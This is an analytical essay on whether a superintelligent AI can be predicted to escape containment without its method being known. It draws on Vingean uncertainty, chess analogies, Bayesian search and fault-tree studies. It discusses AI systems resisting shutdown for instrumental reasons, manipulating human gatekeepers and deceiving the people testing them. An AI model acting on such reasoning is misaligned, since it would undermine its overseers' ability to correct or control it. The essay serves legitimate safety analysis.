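# Predicting that an AI will escape containment without knowing how

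## What does it mean to predict an outcome without predicting the steps?

In AI safety, containment means restricting what an AI system can reach or affect, for example by cutting its network access. People in the field often call the enclosure a box. Monitoring means watching what a system does so that its operators can stop it if it oversteps its limits. Developers already use both on current systems. A superintelligence, a system far better than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks, would be harder to contain and monitor, but nobody has built one yet.

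Some writers on AI predict that a contained superintelligence would find a way out, meaning any way of gaining influence that its operators did not grant, whether through a technical flaw or through a person. Asked which way it would find, they say they don't know and wouldn't expect to, since the system is better at finding exits than they are, but they are still confident that it would find one. Whether this answer is evasive depends first on whether a person, in any field, can have good grounds for predicting how a process ends without knowing the steps.

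### A character smarter than the author

*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on advanced AI, opens with a recollection by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Vinge wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence but never did. When he tried something similar, the magazine editor John Campbell sent a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can tell readers that a character's plan is brilliant, but the plan on the page will be no better than the author can devise. Extra time helps a little, because a writer can spend a week on a reply that the character gives in a second, but this makes the character think faster than the author without making the character's thinking much deeper.

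The engineer Eric Drexler proposed that people could safely use the results of superhuman machines by physically confining the machines or building rules into them. Vinge rejected this proposal in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), arguing that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He described a person locked in a house by keepers who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of that person's own time, he wrote, they would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set the prisoner free.

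At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thought takes about half a minute of the keepers' time. Vinge did not say what the advice would be. He regarded speed alone as the weak form of superhuman intelligence, and doubted that running a dog's mind very fast for a thousand years would produce a human insight.

The same essay also describes science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future", and *Talk for USENIX'05* (Vinge, 2005) describes what follows the arrival of superhuman intelligence as intrinsically less predictable than earlier technological advances. Vinge was therefore sure that a confined AI would escape, and also that people could foresee little of what came after. These views are consistent only if we can know something about where a mind's actions will lead without knowing what the actions will be.

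The editor's remark is an instance of what Arbital calls *Vinge's Principle*: in domains too complicated for perfect play, unlike tic-tac-toe, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in May 1997. If you could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, you could make those moves yourself and play at least as well. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not foresee its moves.

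As one reader of the entry objected, a person could predict Deep Blue exactly by working through its program with pencil and paper, but this would be too slow to help. Murray Campbell, one of the machine's designers, explained in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that it searched between 100 and 200 million positions a second. Someone who checked one position a second would need between three and six years to reproduce one second of that search, and would only be running Deep Blue very slowly, without foreseeing anything. The principle applies to forecasters who have limited time and must rely on their own understanding.

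Those same programmers did know how Deep Blue evaluated its moves, and they knew that its play would steer the game towards a win for Deep Blue. Their position is called Vingean uncertainty, which means being unsure what a smarter agent will do while being fairly sure what result it will bring about. As a chess program gets stronger, you become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. Arbital explicitly contrasts this with the view that we can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves.

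We can be fairly sure of the result without knowing the moves only when one side is clearly stronger. Murray Campbell thought a drawn match was the most probable result in 1997, and he still expected a draw going into the last game. He knew the machine would play toward a win, but not whether it was strong enough to beat that opponent.

### Kasparov's opponent and the drive to the airport

*Belief in Intelligence*, a 2008 essay on the site Read the Sequences, describes this kind of prediction. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is a leading proponent of the escape prediction. He imagines Kasparov playing chess against a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their levels apart by looking at the board. To guess either man's move in a given position, he would look for the best move he could find, so he would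 make the same guess for both, but he still expects Kasparov to win.

His second example is a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight at each intersection, but you can predict before you get in that it will arrive at the airport. You would make the same prediction if your friend lived in another part of the city and took a different route.

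This is an unusual way to make a prediction. Astronomers forecast the motions of the planets by starting from where the planets are now and running a model forward step by step. Some simple processes allow a shortcut. If a coin starts heads up and flips once a minute, it will show heads after a hundred minutes, and you can know this without picturing the hundred flips. But the same rule also predicts every step along the way, such as minute 37. Your knowledge of your friend lets you predict the destination but none of the turns, even if you don't know where the trip starts.

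To predict that your friend will get you to the airport without predicting his route, you must know that he wants you to catch the flight, that he plans well enough to get you there, and that he knows the city. Yudkowsky treats this last condition as a relation between the driver and the city, which you can be sure holds without knowing any street names yourself. In the chess case, the goal is to win under the rules of the game, the competence is Kasparov's strength relative to Mr. G's, and the fit between player and setting is Kasparov's mastery of chess in particular. You could not make the same forecast about Kasparov playing bridge, or about a well-meaning driver who moved to the city yesterday.

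The airport example also assumes that some road leads to the airport. That is obvious in an ordinary city, but the builders of an AI's containment have tried to leave no way out, and much of the disagreement is about whether one exists.

However, a forecaster can sometimes make a prediction without knowing an agent's final goal. Arbital gives the example of someone finding a giant alien machine. If it contained superconducting cables, an observer could infer that they were an efficient way to carry power from one place to another, and that the designer was capable, without knowing what the power was for. An observer can therefore be more confident about an agent's means than about its ends, because very different projects call for the same means.

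### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

A thought experiment on Arbital separates forecasting the result of a game from making many vague forecasts about its moves. Suppose you are playing chess against Deep Blue, and before each of its turns you write down a probability for every legal move it could make. Your probabilities can be well calibrated even if you know little. If there are twenty legal moves and you give each of them 5 per cent, you are well calibrated because moves you give 5 per cent happen 5 per cent of the time.

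Suppose Deep Blue were replaced with RandomBlue, a player that picks each move at random, using the probabilities you would have assigned to Deep Blue's moves in that position. Your forecast of the next move would be the same for both players, but your forecast of the game's result would be very different. AISafety.info's *What is Vingean uncertainty?* makes the same comparison with the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen and the chess engine Stockfish. An ordinary player would almost certainly lose to either of them, but could win or lose against an opponent who picks at random among reasonable-looking moves.

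Suppose that in each position you assign a 2 per cent probability to Deep Blue playing a move that looks like a plain blunder, because it may have found a use for one. RandomBlue will then play such a move about one turn in fifty, and over forty turns it has a 55 per cent chance of playing at least one. Most of these moves will be real blunders. For all you can tell, Deep Blue might play such moves just as often. The difference is that Deep Blue plays one only when its search has ranked it above all the other moves.

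This is why a surprising move is bad news for you if Deep Blue plays it and good news if RandomBlue does. The probability you assign to Deep Blue playing some move $x$ is your probability that it calculates $EU[x] > EU[y]$ for every other legal move $y$, where $EU$ is the machine's estimate of its chance of winning after the move. Suppose you expected $x$ and it plays $z$, to which you had assigned almost no probability. You have learned that $EU[z] > EU[x]$. You may have overrated $x$, but $z$ also had to beat every other legal move, and the most likely explanation is that $z$ is much stronger than you believed. You should now expect the game to go worse for you than you did before. If RandomBlue plays $z$, it has picked at random a move that you had good reason to think poor, so you can expect to win sooner.

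Yudkowsky contrasts the "creative unpredictability" of intelligence with the merely "noisy" unpredictability of a random number generator. Yampolskiy (2019) used his phrase as an epigraph to *Unpredictability of AI*, which treats the unpredictability of AI as a formal impossibility result.

In practice, it can be hard to tell a surprising move that is strong from one that is random. For the radio report *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, Foo (2014) interviewed Murray Campbell about the end of the first game of the 1997 match, when Deep Blue was losing and switched at the last second from a move that would have prolonged the game to a very bad one. Campbell said a bug had made the machine play a random move, so for one turn Deep Blue was something like RandomBlue. He had heard that Kasparov's team sat up that night looking for the logic in the move. He suspects that this contributed to an exaggerated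 respect for the machine, which led Kasparov to resign game two in a position he could have drawn. Kasparov denied, through his aide Mig Greengard, that the move had any effect on him, but Greengard's own account of game two is similar. Deep Blue declined a trap and played a very strong move that Kasparov had thought no computer would play. When it later made a mistake, Kasparov did not believe it was one, because the computer, Greengard said, "gets the benefit of the doubt". On either account, Kasparov lost half a point because he took surprise as a sign of strength, an inference that is only as reliable as one's estimate of the opponent.

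### Why the two forecasts can differ

There is something irregular about holding both forecasts. A game's result depends on nothing except its sequence of moves, and by the chain rule of probability the chance of a whole sequence is the product of the chances of its moves, each taken given the moves before it:

$$P(m_1, \dots, m_n) = P(m_1)\,P(m_2 \mid m_1)\cdots P(m_n \mid m_1, \dots, m_{n-1})$$

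If you assign the same probabilities to Deep Blue's and RandomBlue's moves at every turn, and you answer both opponents in the same way, you must also assign the same probability to every complete game. You would then have the same chance of beating Deep Blue as of beating RandomBlue, which nobody believes.

You can escape the conclusion because you are not logically omniscient. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) define logical omniscience as the assumption that an agent already knows all the consequences of its beliefs, and note that this is a flaw in almost every formal theory of intelligence. Alignment Forum's *Logical Uncertainty* uses the example of whether the googolth digit of pi is odd (a googol is a one followed by a hundred zeros). Arithmetic determines the answer, but a sensible person who can't do the arithmetic says 50 per cent. Similarly, the program and the position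 together determine Deep Blue's next move, but you spread your probability over twenty moves because you can't carry out the computation.

Suppose an onlooker knew Deep Blue's program and could run it instantly. She would put all her probability on one move each turn, so a RandomBlue that drew its moves from her probabilities would play exactly like Deep Blue, and her forecast of the result would match the one implied by her move probabilities. Your two forecasts disagree because you know that the machine searches well and selects moves for winning, which helps you predict the result but doesn't give you better odds on the next move. A critic may fairly call that inconsistent. One of the two forecasts has to be given up, and it makes more sense to give up the one built from forty guesses about positions you didn't understand, since your belief in the machine's strength can rest on its record.

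### Is "it is intelligent" ignorance in disguise?

If calling Kasparov highly intelligent doesn't help us predict any particular move, it is fair to ask whether the description means anything. Yudkowsky asks nearly the same question about his own belief, wondering whether it is total ignorance in disguise. An opponent of the escape prediction could object more strongly that "it would think of something" seems compatible with anything the system might do.

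He answers that the belief is about the game's final position. Every possible final position is a win for Kasparov, a draw, or a win for Mr. G, counting a resignation as a loss. Someone who knows nothing about either player has no reason to favour Kasparov. If you think Kasparov is the better player, you move probability into the first class, and the better you think he is, the more you move. The claim sounds vague because each class contains an enormous number of positions, but a vast number of final positions would still count against it. If you give Kasparov a 90 per cent chance of winning each game and he wins five or fewer out of ten, that result had about one chance in 600 under your forecast.

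A prediction of escape can have the same sort of content. It concentrates probability on outcomes in which the system gains influence that nobody granted it, and successful containment would count against it. But it is harder to test, because containment has no set end at which to check the result, as a chess game does. Someone who predicts an escape "eventually" can maintain the prediction through any number of years without one. The forecast can fail only if the forecaster specifies a time period, the kind of system, and the kind of containment.

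## How does the argument get from a smarter system to an escape?

It takes little argument to forecast that Kasparov will beat Mr. G, because both men are trying to win, the game allows one of them to, and Kasparov is the better player. To forecast that a superintelligence will get out of its box, you need three premises that correspond roughly to these:

1. The system aims at something that getting out would serve.
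2. An exit exists.
3. The system can find the exit and use it before its keepers stop it.

If all three premises are true, the system will escape, and you can predict this without knowing how. A critic can reject any one of them and accept the other two.

Proponents often defend these premises as part of a larger claim. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that a superintelligence could defeat humanity as a whole. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes them as saying that this "looks to us like a very easy call" and guessing that the superintelligence would use technology people had not thought possible. A reviewer for the legal and policy site Lawfare considers the book's central thesis unproven. The reviewer thinks the book leaves open, among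 other questions, whether a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) would succeed.

### Why would it try to get out?

The system doesn't have to hate confinement to try to escape. *Resources for Chapter 3*, a page on the book's website, explains that when Yudkowsky and Soares say an AI "wants" something, they mean that it reliably steers towards certain outcomes and adapts to obstacles, whether or not it feels anything. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so you can't infer a superintelligence's goal from its intelligence. But he also argues that many different final goals call for the same intermediate steps, as with the alien machine and its cables.

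Staying in operation is one of those steps. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, also on the book's website, gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee. The robot doesn't fear death, but it will get out of the way of a truck if it is smart enough to notice that it can't fetch coffee after being crushed. A boxed system is in a similar position if its operators might rewrite it or shut it down. In *Instrumental Convergence*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that such a system faces a deadline it doesn't control, which might push it to act too early.

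We can write the system's choice as an inequality. Let $p$ be its own estimate of its chance of getting out if it tries. Trying is worthwhile when

$$p\,V_{\text{out}} + (1-p)\,V_{\text{caught}} > V_{\text{stay}}$$

where the three values measure how well its goal fares if it gets out, if its keepers catch it, and if it stays put. With invented values of 100, 0 and 10, the system tries once $p$ is above 10 per cent. If it expects its operators to rewrite it tomorrow, so that staying is worth only 1, anything above 1 per cent is enough.

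The first premise can also fail. Suppose a system aims only to finish one proof and can do so without escaping. Then $V_{\text{stay}}$ is as high as $V_{\text{out}}$, and an escape attempt is not worth any risk. Proponents would reply that few goals are this limited, since more time and computers improve the odds of achieving nearly anything.

The system must also know enough to see that it has a choice. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* lists two abilities that would lead a system to resist someone pressing its off switch. One is understanding, at least roughly, that it is a computer with an off switch and that it probably won't achieve its goals if someone uses the switch. The other is working backwards from a goal to the actions that would achieve it, across many subjects. Deep Blue had neither ability, and nobody expected it to resist being switched off.

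The case for this premise came largely from reasoning about idealised agents. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares call the earlier arguments compelling but "primarily philosophical", and set out to give them a mathematical form. Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* reports that researchers at MIRI looked for a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to get itself shut down, and did not find one. Their failure is some evidence that the problem is hard, but it doesn't show how strongly a real trained system would resist shutdown.

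### A chess game has a winner, but a box may have no exit

A strong player can win only from a position where a win is possible. If Kasparov has a king and a knight against Mr. G's bare king, he will never win, however badly Mr. G plays, because no arrangement of those three pieces is checkmate. An ordinary game starts from a position in which either side can lose by playing badly. The builders of a box choose the starting position, and they are trying to set up one like the knight ending, from which the system could not escape however clever it was.

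Yudkowsky and Soares agree that people could build such a box. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the book's website, they suggest burying the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and never letting anyone near them. They call the result safe but useless, since people build a superintelligence so that it can affect the world.

Suppose the operators instead let the system talk to one person, Alice, and hope to get new technology through her. Because no human could have invented this technology, Alice will almost certainly have to carry out steps that she doesn't fully understand. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the system can then act in the world using Alice's arms and legs. They think a sufficiently smart system could probably manipulate even a paranoid gatekeeper, the person with the power to let it out, but their argument doesn't depend on this, because Alice is already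 following the system's instructions.

In *The Singularity*, a reply to critics of his 2010 article, the philosopher David Chalmers says that simulated worlds are most likely to leak when somebody is watching them. The article considered an ideal he called the leakproof singularity, in which researchers develop AI inside a virtual world that nothing can get out of. Chalmers concluded that this was impossible, or at least pointless, because a system that is of any use or interest to us must have some effect on us, and we must at least be able to observe it. Observation lets information out of the virtual world, and it reaches people who can let the system out.

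Chalmers thought that a system as far beyond us as we are beyond mice could work out what to say or do to get the researchers to let it out of its virtual world. To prevent this, the researchers would also have to keep information about themselves out of that world. A system that had read human texts could model human psychology, and quirks in the virtual world's design might give it clues about the designers. Chalmers still recommended virtual worlds for the early stages of AI because he thought they were safer than giving a system a body.

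These arguments show that a useful box must let something out, but not that it must let out enough to give the system influence nobody granted it. Suppose the operators use the system only to find the prime factors of large numbers. They can check each answer by multiplying the factors together, and since each number has only one set of prime factors, the system has almost no choice beyond whether to answer. Some people would find this machine very useful. It might still get out through a flaw in its hardware or software, but it is hard to see how its answers would help it escape.

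Yudkowsky's response depends on what people would want a superintelligence for. In *AGI Ruin*, the task that matters is one big enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. He claims that no output could both accomplish this and be simple enough for humans to check before using it. If he is right, the second premise is very plausible for any box he would consider worth building. It is much less plausible for a system that does a narrow job and gives answers people can verify, so two people who disagree about the premise may just be imagining different jobs.

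Developers have mostly not limited their systems to a narrow job. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AI companies connect their systems to the internet and let them run code, because a system that can do more earns more money. Anyone who tries to contain such a system therefore starts with many openings that its developers made deliberately.

### The air conditioner and the tic-tac-toe board

The builders can close only the exits they think of, and they can't think of them all if the agent is cognitively uncontainable. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* uses this term for an agent whose possible strategies we cannot all hold in our minds. An agent smarter than us is usually uncontainable in this sense, for the same reason that Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves.

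However, an agent can also be uncontainable without being smarter than its keepers. In a rich domain, which has so many options or unknown rules that people cannot survey them all, a program might surprise people by searching among options they handle badly, even if it is less competent than they are overall. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things can be read this way. Surprising behavior therefore doesn't by itself show a large capability gap, meaning that the system is much better than its keepers at the tasks that matter for getting out.

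Tic-tac-toe is the standard exception. Two players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, many of them equivalent, so a person can learn to play perfectly. A superintelligence could do no better than draw against them. Arbital adds that the game takes place in the real world, so a machine that could reach the internet would have options beyond the nine squares, such as offering a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player in the face.

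The number of options matters less than what they can achieve. Arbital calls a problem rich if extra computing power keeps yielding better solutions than the best one so far. A problem might instead have an astronomical number of possible answers that are all equally useless except for one, which no feasible search would find. Intelligence gives little advantage there, as in tic-tac-toe. The designer of a box would like the system to have few options for influencing the outside world, or else options that it could not use much better with more computing power. Twenty yes-or-no answers allow over a million different sequences, more than there are possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a system could do little with them if they only determined which of two equally safe alloys a laboratory tested each day.

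Strong uncontainability is a more demanding condition, in which we would not recognise the agent's strategy as workable even if someone showed it to us in advance. A person from the eleventh century who was asked how to cool a house might sensibly suggest running water from a nearby river over the surfaces, but they would not suggest an air conditioner. An air conditioner heats a gas by compressing it, releases the heat outdoors, and then cools the gas by letting it expand. Even with an exact drawing, the person would have no reason to expect cold air to come out of the machine, because they don't know how pressure relates to temperature or how electricity could drive a compressor. They could change their mind if you explained these facts or switched the machine on.

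Yudkowsky applies this to containment in *AGI Ruin*. He lists optical illusions, hypnosis, psychosis, mania and afterimages as signs that we understand human minds very poorly. In a contest over something as complicated as the mind, he argues, you should expect to lose to a strategy that you would not understand even if you saw it. He concludes that boxing can only work on relatively weak systems, because "the human operators are not secure systems". His examples show that some inputs affect people in ways they would not have predicted, but making someone see an afterimage is very different from making them open a door. Hypnosis is more relevant because it can affect behaviour through suggestion, but Yudkowsky doesn't show that a system could use it, or anything like it, on a keeper who is determined to refuse.

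The medieval comparison also has a weakness. People in the twentieth century could invent the air conditioner because they had the results of centuries of experiments, not because they had better brains than people in the eleventh. A boxed system can't run experiments on the outside world, so it would have to infer the unknown facts from the data its makers gave it. Proponents argue that if one group of humans could outstrip another this far with equal brains, a system with a better mind should be able to go further still. This follows only if intelligence can take the place of experiment, which the history of the air conditioner doesn't show. Quirk has a related doubt about the 2025 book. He thinks an AI would need a leap of creativity to see the new options, and he doesn't feel that Yudkowsky and Soares have shown it would be that creative.

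Proponents have two general arguments for expecting strong uncontainability. The first is about a particular domain, human psychology, which is complicated and much of which is unknown. The ways people have found to exploit it were often surprising, so there are probably more. The second is historical. Every earlier generation that tried to set limits on later technology would have missed things that depended on unknown laws, and it would be a coincidence if ours were the first to know all the laws that matter. The SSC Podcast (2025) gives a version of the historical argument in which a chimpanzee climbs a tree and feels safe from humans because it cannot imagine ladders, chainsaws or helicopters.

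One general argument on the other side is that we know some domains well enough to set firm limits on what any intelligence could do. Chemists know the rules of chemical reactions precisely and know why they hold, so they can be confident that no intelligence will turn lead into gold by mixing ordinary reagents. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* extends this to physics in general, arguing that a superintelligence may refine our understanding but is very unlikely to overturn the laws we already know.

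The other argument starts from the apparent absence of aliens. If undiscovered physics allowed travel faster than light, their absence would be even harder to explain, so it is weak evidence against undiscovered physics with effects that large.

Both of these arguments concern the laws of nature, and they work best against exits that would need new physics. But a box consists mostly of software, computer chips, working procedures and people, and an exit through a person's judgement or a programmer's mistake would break no law of physics. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* illustrates how far ordinary means can go with the example of Trevor Rainbolt, who correctly guessed that a photograph showing nothing but blue sky came from Indonesia. Most people would have called this impossible, although he is human and subject to the same physics as everyone else.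 A single correct guess could be luck, however.

### What the three premises multiply to

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 0.8 chance that the system tries to get out and a 0.3 chance that an exit exists. If it does try and there is an exit, suppose it has a 0.99 chance of finding the exit and using it in time. The chance of an escape is then

$$0.8 \times 0.3 \times 0.99 \approx 0.24$$

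Someone who is nearly sure that every box has an exit might use 0.95 for the second factor and leave the others alone:

$$0.8 \times 0.95 \times 0.99 \approx 0.75$$

These two people agree about how the system would behave and how capable it is. They disagree about whether it will probably escape only because they have different beliefs about the box.

A more intelligent system raises the last factor, but that factor was already 0.99 and can only rise to 1, so the first person's estimate stays at 0.24 even if the system searches perfectly. The comparison with chess is most misleading here, because greater skill can make winning at chess nearly certain but can only raise the chance of escape to the chance that the system tries and has an exit to find.

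Intelligence could still affect the second factor in two ways. First, some exits exist only for a capable system. For example, a keeper who would refuse a clumsy request to open the box might agree to a brilliant one. Second, the builders may have arrived at 0.3 by listing the exits they could imagine and judging how well they had closed them. A strongly uncontainable system may have exits that were not on the list. Those exits would have been there from the start, so 0.3 was too low, and the builders should raise it before they switch the system on. The main dispute is over how far they should raise it.

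Proponents themselves have left a version of this question open. They ask how confident anyone could reasonably be, at most and under the best conditions, that a sandbox (a sealed computing environment) had truly contained an AI with no rich output channel, such as free conversation with a person. They ask whether that probability is more like 20 per cent or 80 per cent.

The first factor doesn't apply to this question, because a sandbox is no stronger when the system inside it doesn't try to escape. If the chance of an exit is 0.3, the probability that the sandbox holds against a system that does try is $1 - 0.3 \times 0.99$, or about 70 per cent. If the chance of an exit is 0.95, that probability is about 6 per cent. An answer of "80 per cent" implies that the chance of an exit is about 0.2, and "20 per cent" implies about 0.8.

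That is a very wide range for people who otherwise sound confident, but the question is about a contained system that has nobody to talk to. The confident predictions are about systems that talk to a person or are used for an ambitious project. Chalmers was nearly certain that a vastly superhuman system would escape if it wanted to, but he meant one that people would at least observe.

### Could "intelligence" prove anything?

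A critic can accept the arithmetic and still object to the 0.99. In the essay *The Futility of Intelligence*, the pseudonymous writer XiXiDu argues that people use the word "intelligence" as an explanation when it explains nothing. He suggests replacing "intelligence" with "magic" in a sentence such as "Superhuman intelligence is able to use the internet to gain physical manipulators". He thinks the new sentence tells you just as much about what will happen. On this view, someone who says a system will get out because it is intelligent has only said that it will get out somehow.

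A reader of the essay replied by comparing "intelligent" with "fast". Saying that a cheetah won a race because it was fast rules out a head start or rivals that weren't trying, even though it doesn't describe the cheetah's muscles. In the same way, "General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent" rules out that he simply had more soldiers, better weapons or good luck. The claim that a system would escape through its intelligence likewise implies that it would get out of a box that a less capable system could not leave, and that it would not need an operator to leave the door open.

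Another reader pointed out that it is hard to tell intelligence from luck after the fact. Suppose a general wins four evenly matched battles in a row. A general with no special skill would do this one time in sixteen. If you first thought skill and luck equally likely, and a skilled general always wins, you should now be about 94 per cent sure that he is skilled. But if you picked him because he had won four times, you also have to consider the generals you ignored. Among sixteen generals with no special skill, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one wins all four.

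The same reader doubted that skill in one field carries over well to another, since a good general may be an ordinary chess player. The first reader answered that a dog would be bad at both, and at mathematics and politics too, no matter how much training it received. He saw no reason why the advantage of greater general intelligence should stop at the human level.

This exchange supports using "intelligence" more narrowly. If the word only names whatever would get the system out, the third premise is true by definition and the objection succeeds. If it means a measured ability at particular tasks, such as finding flaws in software or persuading people, the premise could be false. A record of finding flaws that expert reviewers had missed would support the premise much better than a record of winning at chess, which would be poor evidence.

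You can check whether the argument proves too much by applying it to cases where the answer is known. It would be absurd to predict that a superintelligence will beat a competent adult at tic-tac-toe while confined to the board, or turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. The short form of the argument, "it is smarter than you, so it will find a way", implies that it will do both. The version with three premises doesn't, because its second premise is false in each case. The placeholder objection is therefore a good reply to the short form, but people who defend all three premises still have to show that an exit exists.

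### What would count against each premise

Researchers can test the first premise by openly showing a capable system an exit and observing whether the system uses it. If systems regularly leave such exits alone, even when their task would go better outside, 0.8 is too high. But a system might recognise the test. *AGI Ruin* warns that a system that understands its situation can choose its visible behaviour to deceive the people watching, including about how much it understands. Restraint is therefore more convincing in a system that can't tell a test from the real thing, but such a system is probably less capable than the ones in the prediction.

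To test the third premise, researchers can plant a hidden exit and measure how often systems of increasing ability find and use it before the monitoring stops them. A rate that climbs steadily towards 1 would support 0.99, while a rate that levels off as the systems keep improving at other tasks would count against it. In either case, researchers would have to extrapolate from the tested systems to a superintelligence that nobody has built. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares this to landing a spacecraft on Mars, where engineers can only approximate the conditions until the craft enters the atmosphere.

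The second premise is harder to test, because planting an exit would settle in advance whether the box has one. Builders can make an exit less likely by narrowing the output channel, accepting only answers they can verify, and using parts whose behaviour they understand thoroughly. In some cases they may be able to prove mathematically that a component does only what it should. They can also hire skilled people to look for a way out. If these people find one, the premise is true of that box until someone closes that exit. If they find nothing, that is evidence against the premise, but the evidence is weaker the more capable the system is than the people who searched.

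## If nobody can think of an exit, is that evidence that there is none?

Yudkowsky kept meeting people who said that no combination of words could make them let an AI out of its box. He replies in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that when you can't think of an argument that would convince you, your brain is running a search that "hasn't yet turned up a path". Some argument might still convince you. He had by then played the boxed AI in several role-play games, but his claim doesn't depend on them. It applies just as well to an engineer who has examined a box and found no technical way out.

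A failed search is evidence that there is nothing to find, though it isn't proof. If you look for your keys in a drawer and don't see them, you have some reason to think they aren't there, and the more carefully you looked, the stronger that reason is.

### How much a failed search tells you

Bayes's rule gives the amount. Let $p$ be the probability you gave to an exit before anyone looked, and let $d$ be the chance that the searchers would have found an exit if there was one. If they find nothing, your new probability should be

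$$p' = \frac{(1-d)\,p}{1-d\,p}$$

The numerator is the chance that an exit exists and the searchers missed it, and the denominator is the chance that they find no exit, whether or not one exists.

Suppose you start at 0.5. If the searchers would have found an existing exit 90 per cent of the time, their failure takes you down to $0.05/0.55$, or about 0.09. If they would have found it only 20 per cent of the time, you end at $0.4/0.9$, or about 0.44. So two people can start from the same prior, hear about the same fruitless search, and come away far apart because they disagree about how good the search was. (The prior matters too. Someone who starts at 0.95 ends at about 0.66 after the good search and 0.94 after the poor one.)

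Much of Yudkowsky's essay is about $d$. He suspects that most people who call a problem impossible haven't tried to solve it for even five minutes, and that others would try for five minutes mainly to be able to say they had tried. He adds that a problem that looks impossible at first may look less so after a year or five of study. When people search without expecting or wanting to find an exit, their failure is very weak evidence that there is none.

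Adding searchers raises $d$ only if they miss different things. If an exit exists and five reviewers each have an independent 20 per cent chance of finding it, all five will miss it about a third of the time, so their failure lowers your probability of an exit from 0.5 to about 0.25. But reviewers with the same training tend to have the same blind spots. Suppose half the probability of an exit lies with kinds that no human would recognise as workable, which is the condition of strong uncontainability. Then $d$ can't exceed 0.5 however many people search, and a probability that starts at 0.5 can't fall below a third.

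Search and rescue teams use the same formula. *Cognition in the woods* (Hill, 2012) describes how planners divide a search area into segments and give each one a probability of containing the lost person. They also reserve some probability for the "rest of the world", everywhere outside the area. When a team searches a segment and finds nothing, that segment's probability falls and all the others rise, including that of the rest of the world.

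The same thing happens with a box. Suppose the 0.5 is made up of 0.3 for the kinds of exit that reviewers know how to look for and 0.2 for all other kinds, and that the reviewers have a 90 per cent chance of finding a familiar exit if there is one. If they find nothing, the total probability of an exit drops from 0.5 to about 0.32, but the probability of an unfamiliar exit rises from 0.2 to about 0.27. The builders can fairly say that the box now looks safer, though their critics can fairly reply that any exit it has is probably of a kind nobody was looking for.

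According to Hill, searches most often take too long because the person has left the search area and the planners are slow to look beyond it. If the planners initially gave the rest of the world too little probability, correcting the mistake takes many failed searches. Psychologists have tested whether people generally give too little probability to possibilities they haven't listed.

### A car that won't start

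A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into categories. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people judge a fault tree for a car that won't start. Some college students saw a full tree with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Others saw a pruned tree that lacked three of the six named branches. All the students were told that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility. Each student then divided a hundred delayed trips among the branches shown.

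A student who saw no ignition branch should have counted ignition trouble under "other". That branch should therefore have grown by whatever the first group had given to the missing branches. The same researchers reported the figures in a later survey, *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), along with those for professional mechanics who did the task:

| Who judged | Missing branches | "Other", full tree | "Other", pruned tree | What it should have been |
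|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

People shifted most of the probability of the removed branches to the branches they could still see. The students who saw the first pruned tree blamed the battery for 43 per cent of failures, compared with 26 per cent among those who saw the full tree.

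The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. I would put it less strongly, because there were only 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other.

They did do better by one measure, moving about 40 per cent of the missing probability into "other", while the students with the same pruned tree moved about 16 per cent.

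In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged a starting failure from any cause to be less likely. This result is the more worrying one for a box, because a builder whose list leaves out half the exits may underestimate the total risk of escape, even if the list includes an "everything else" entry.

The figures in the last column come from other participants' answers, not garage records, so the experiment shows that the two groups' answers are inconsistent but not which group was nearer the truth. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, set out to separate three possible explanations, which they call availability, ambiguity and credibility. People may not think of causes that aren't on the page. They may be unsure where a cause belongs, and count an ignition fault under "battery". Or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything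 important. Only the first is a failure of imagination, but misplaced trust in an official list of exits would do as much harm.

### Why the description changes the estimate

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support $s$, roughly the strength of the evidence that a person finds for it. The judged probability of $A$ as against its alternative $\bar{A}$ is

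$$P(A, \bar{A}) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(\bar{A})}$$

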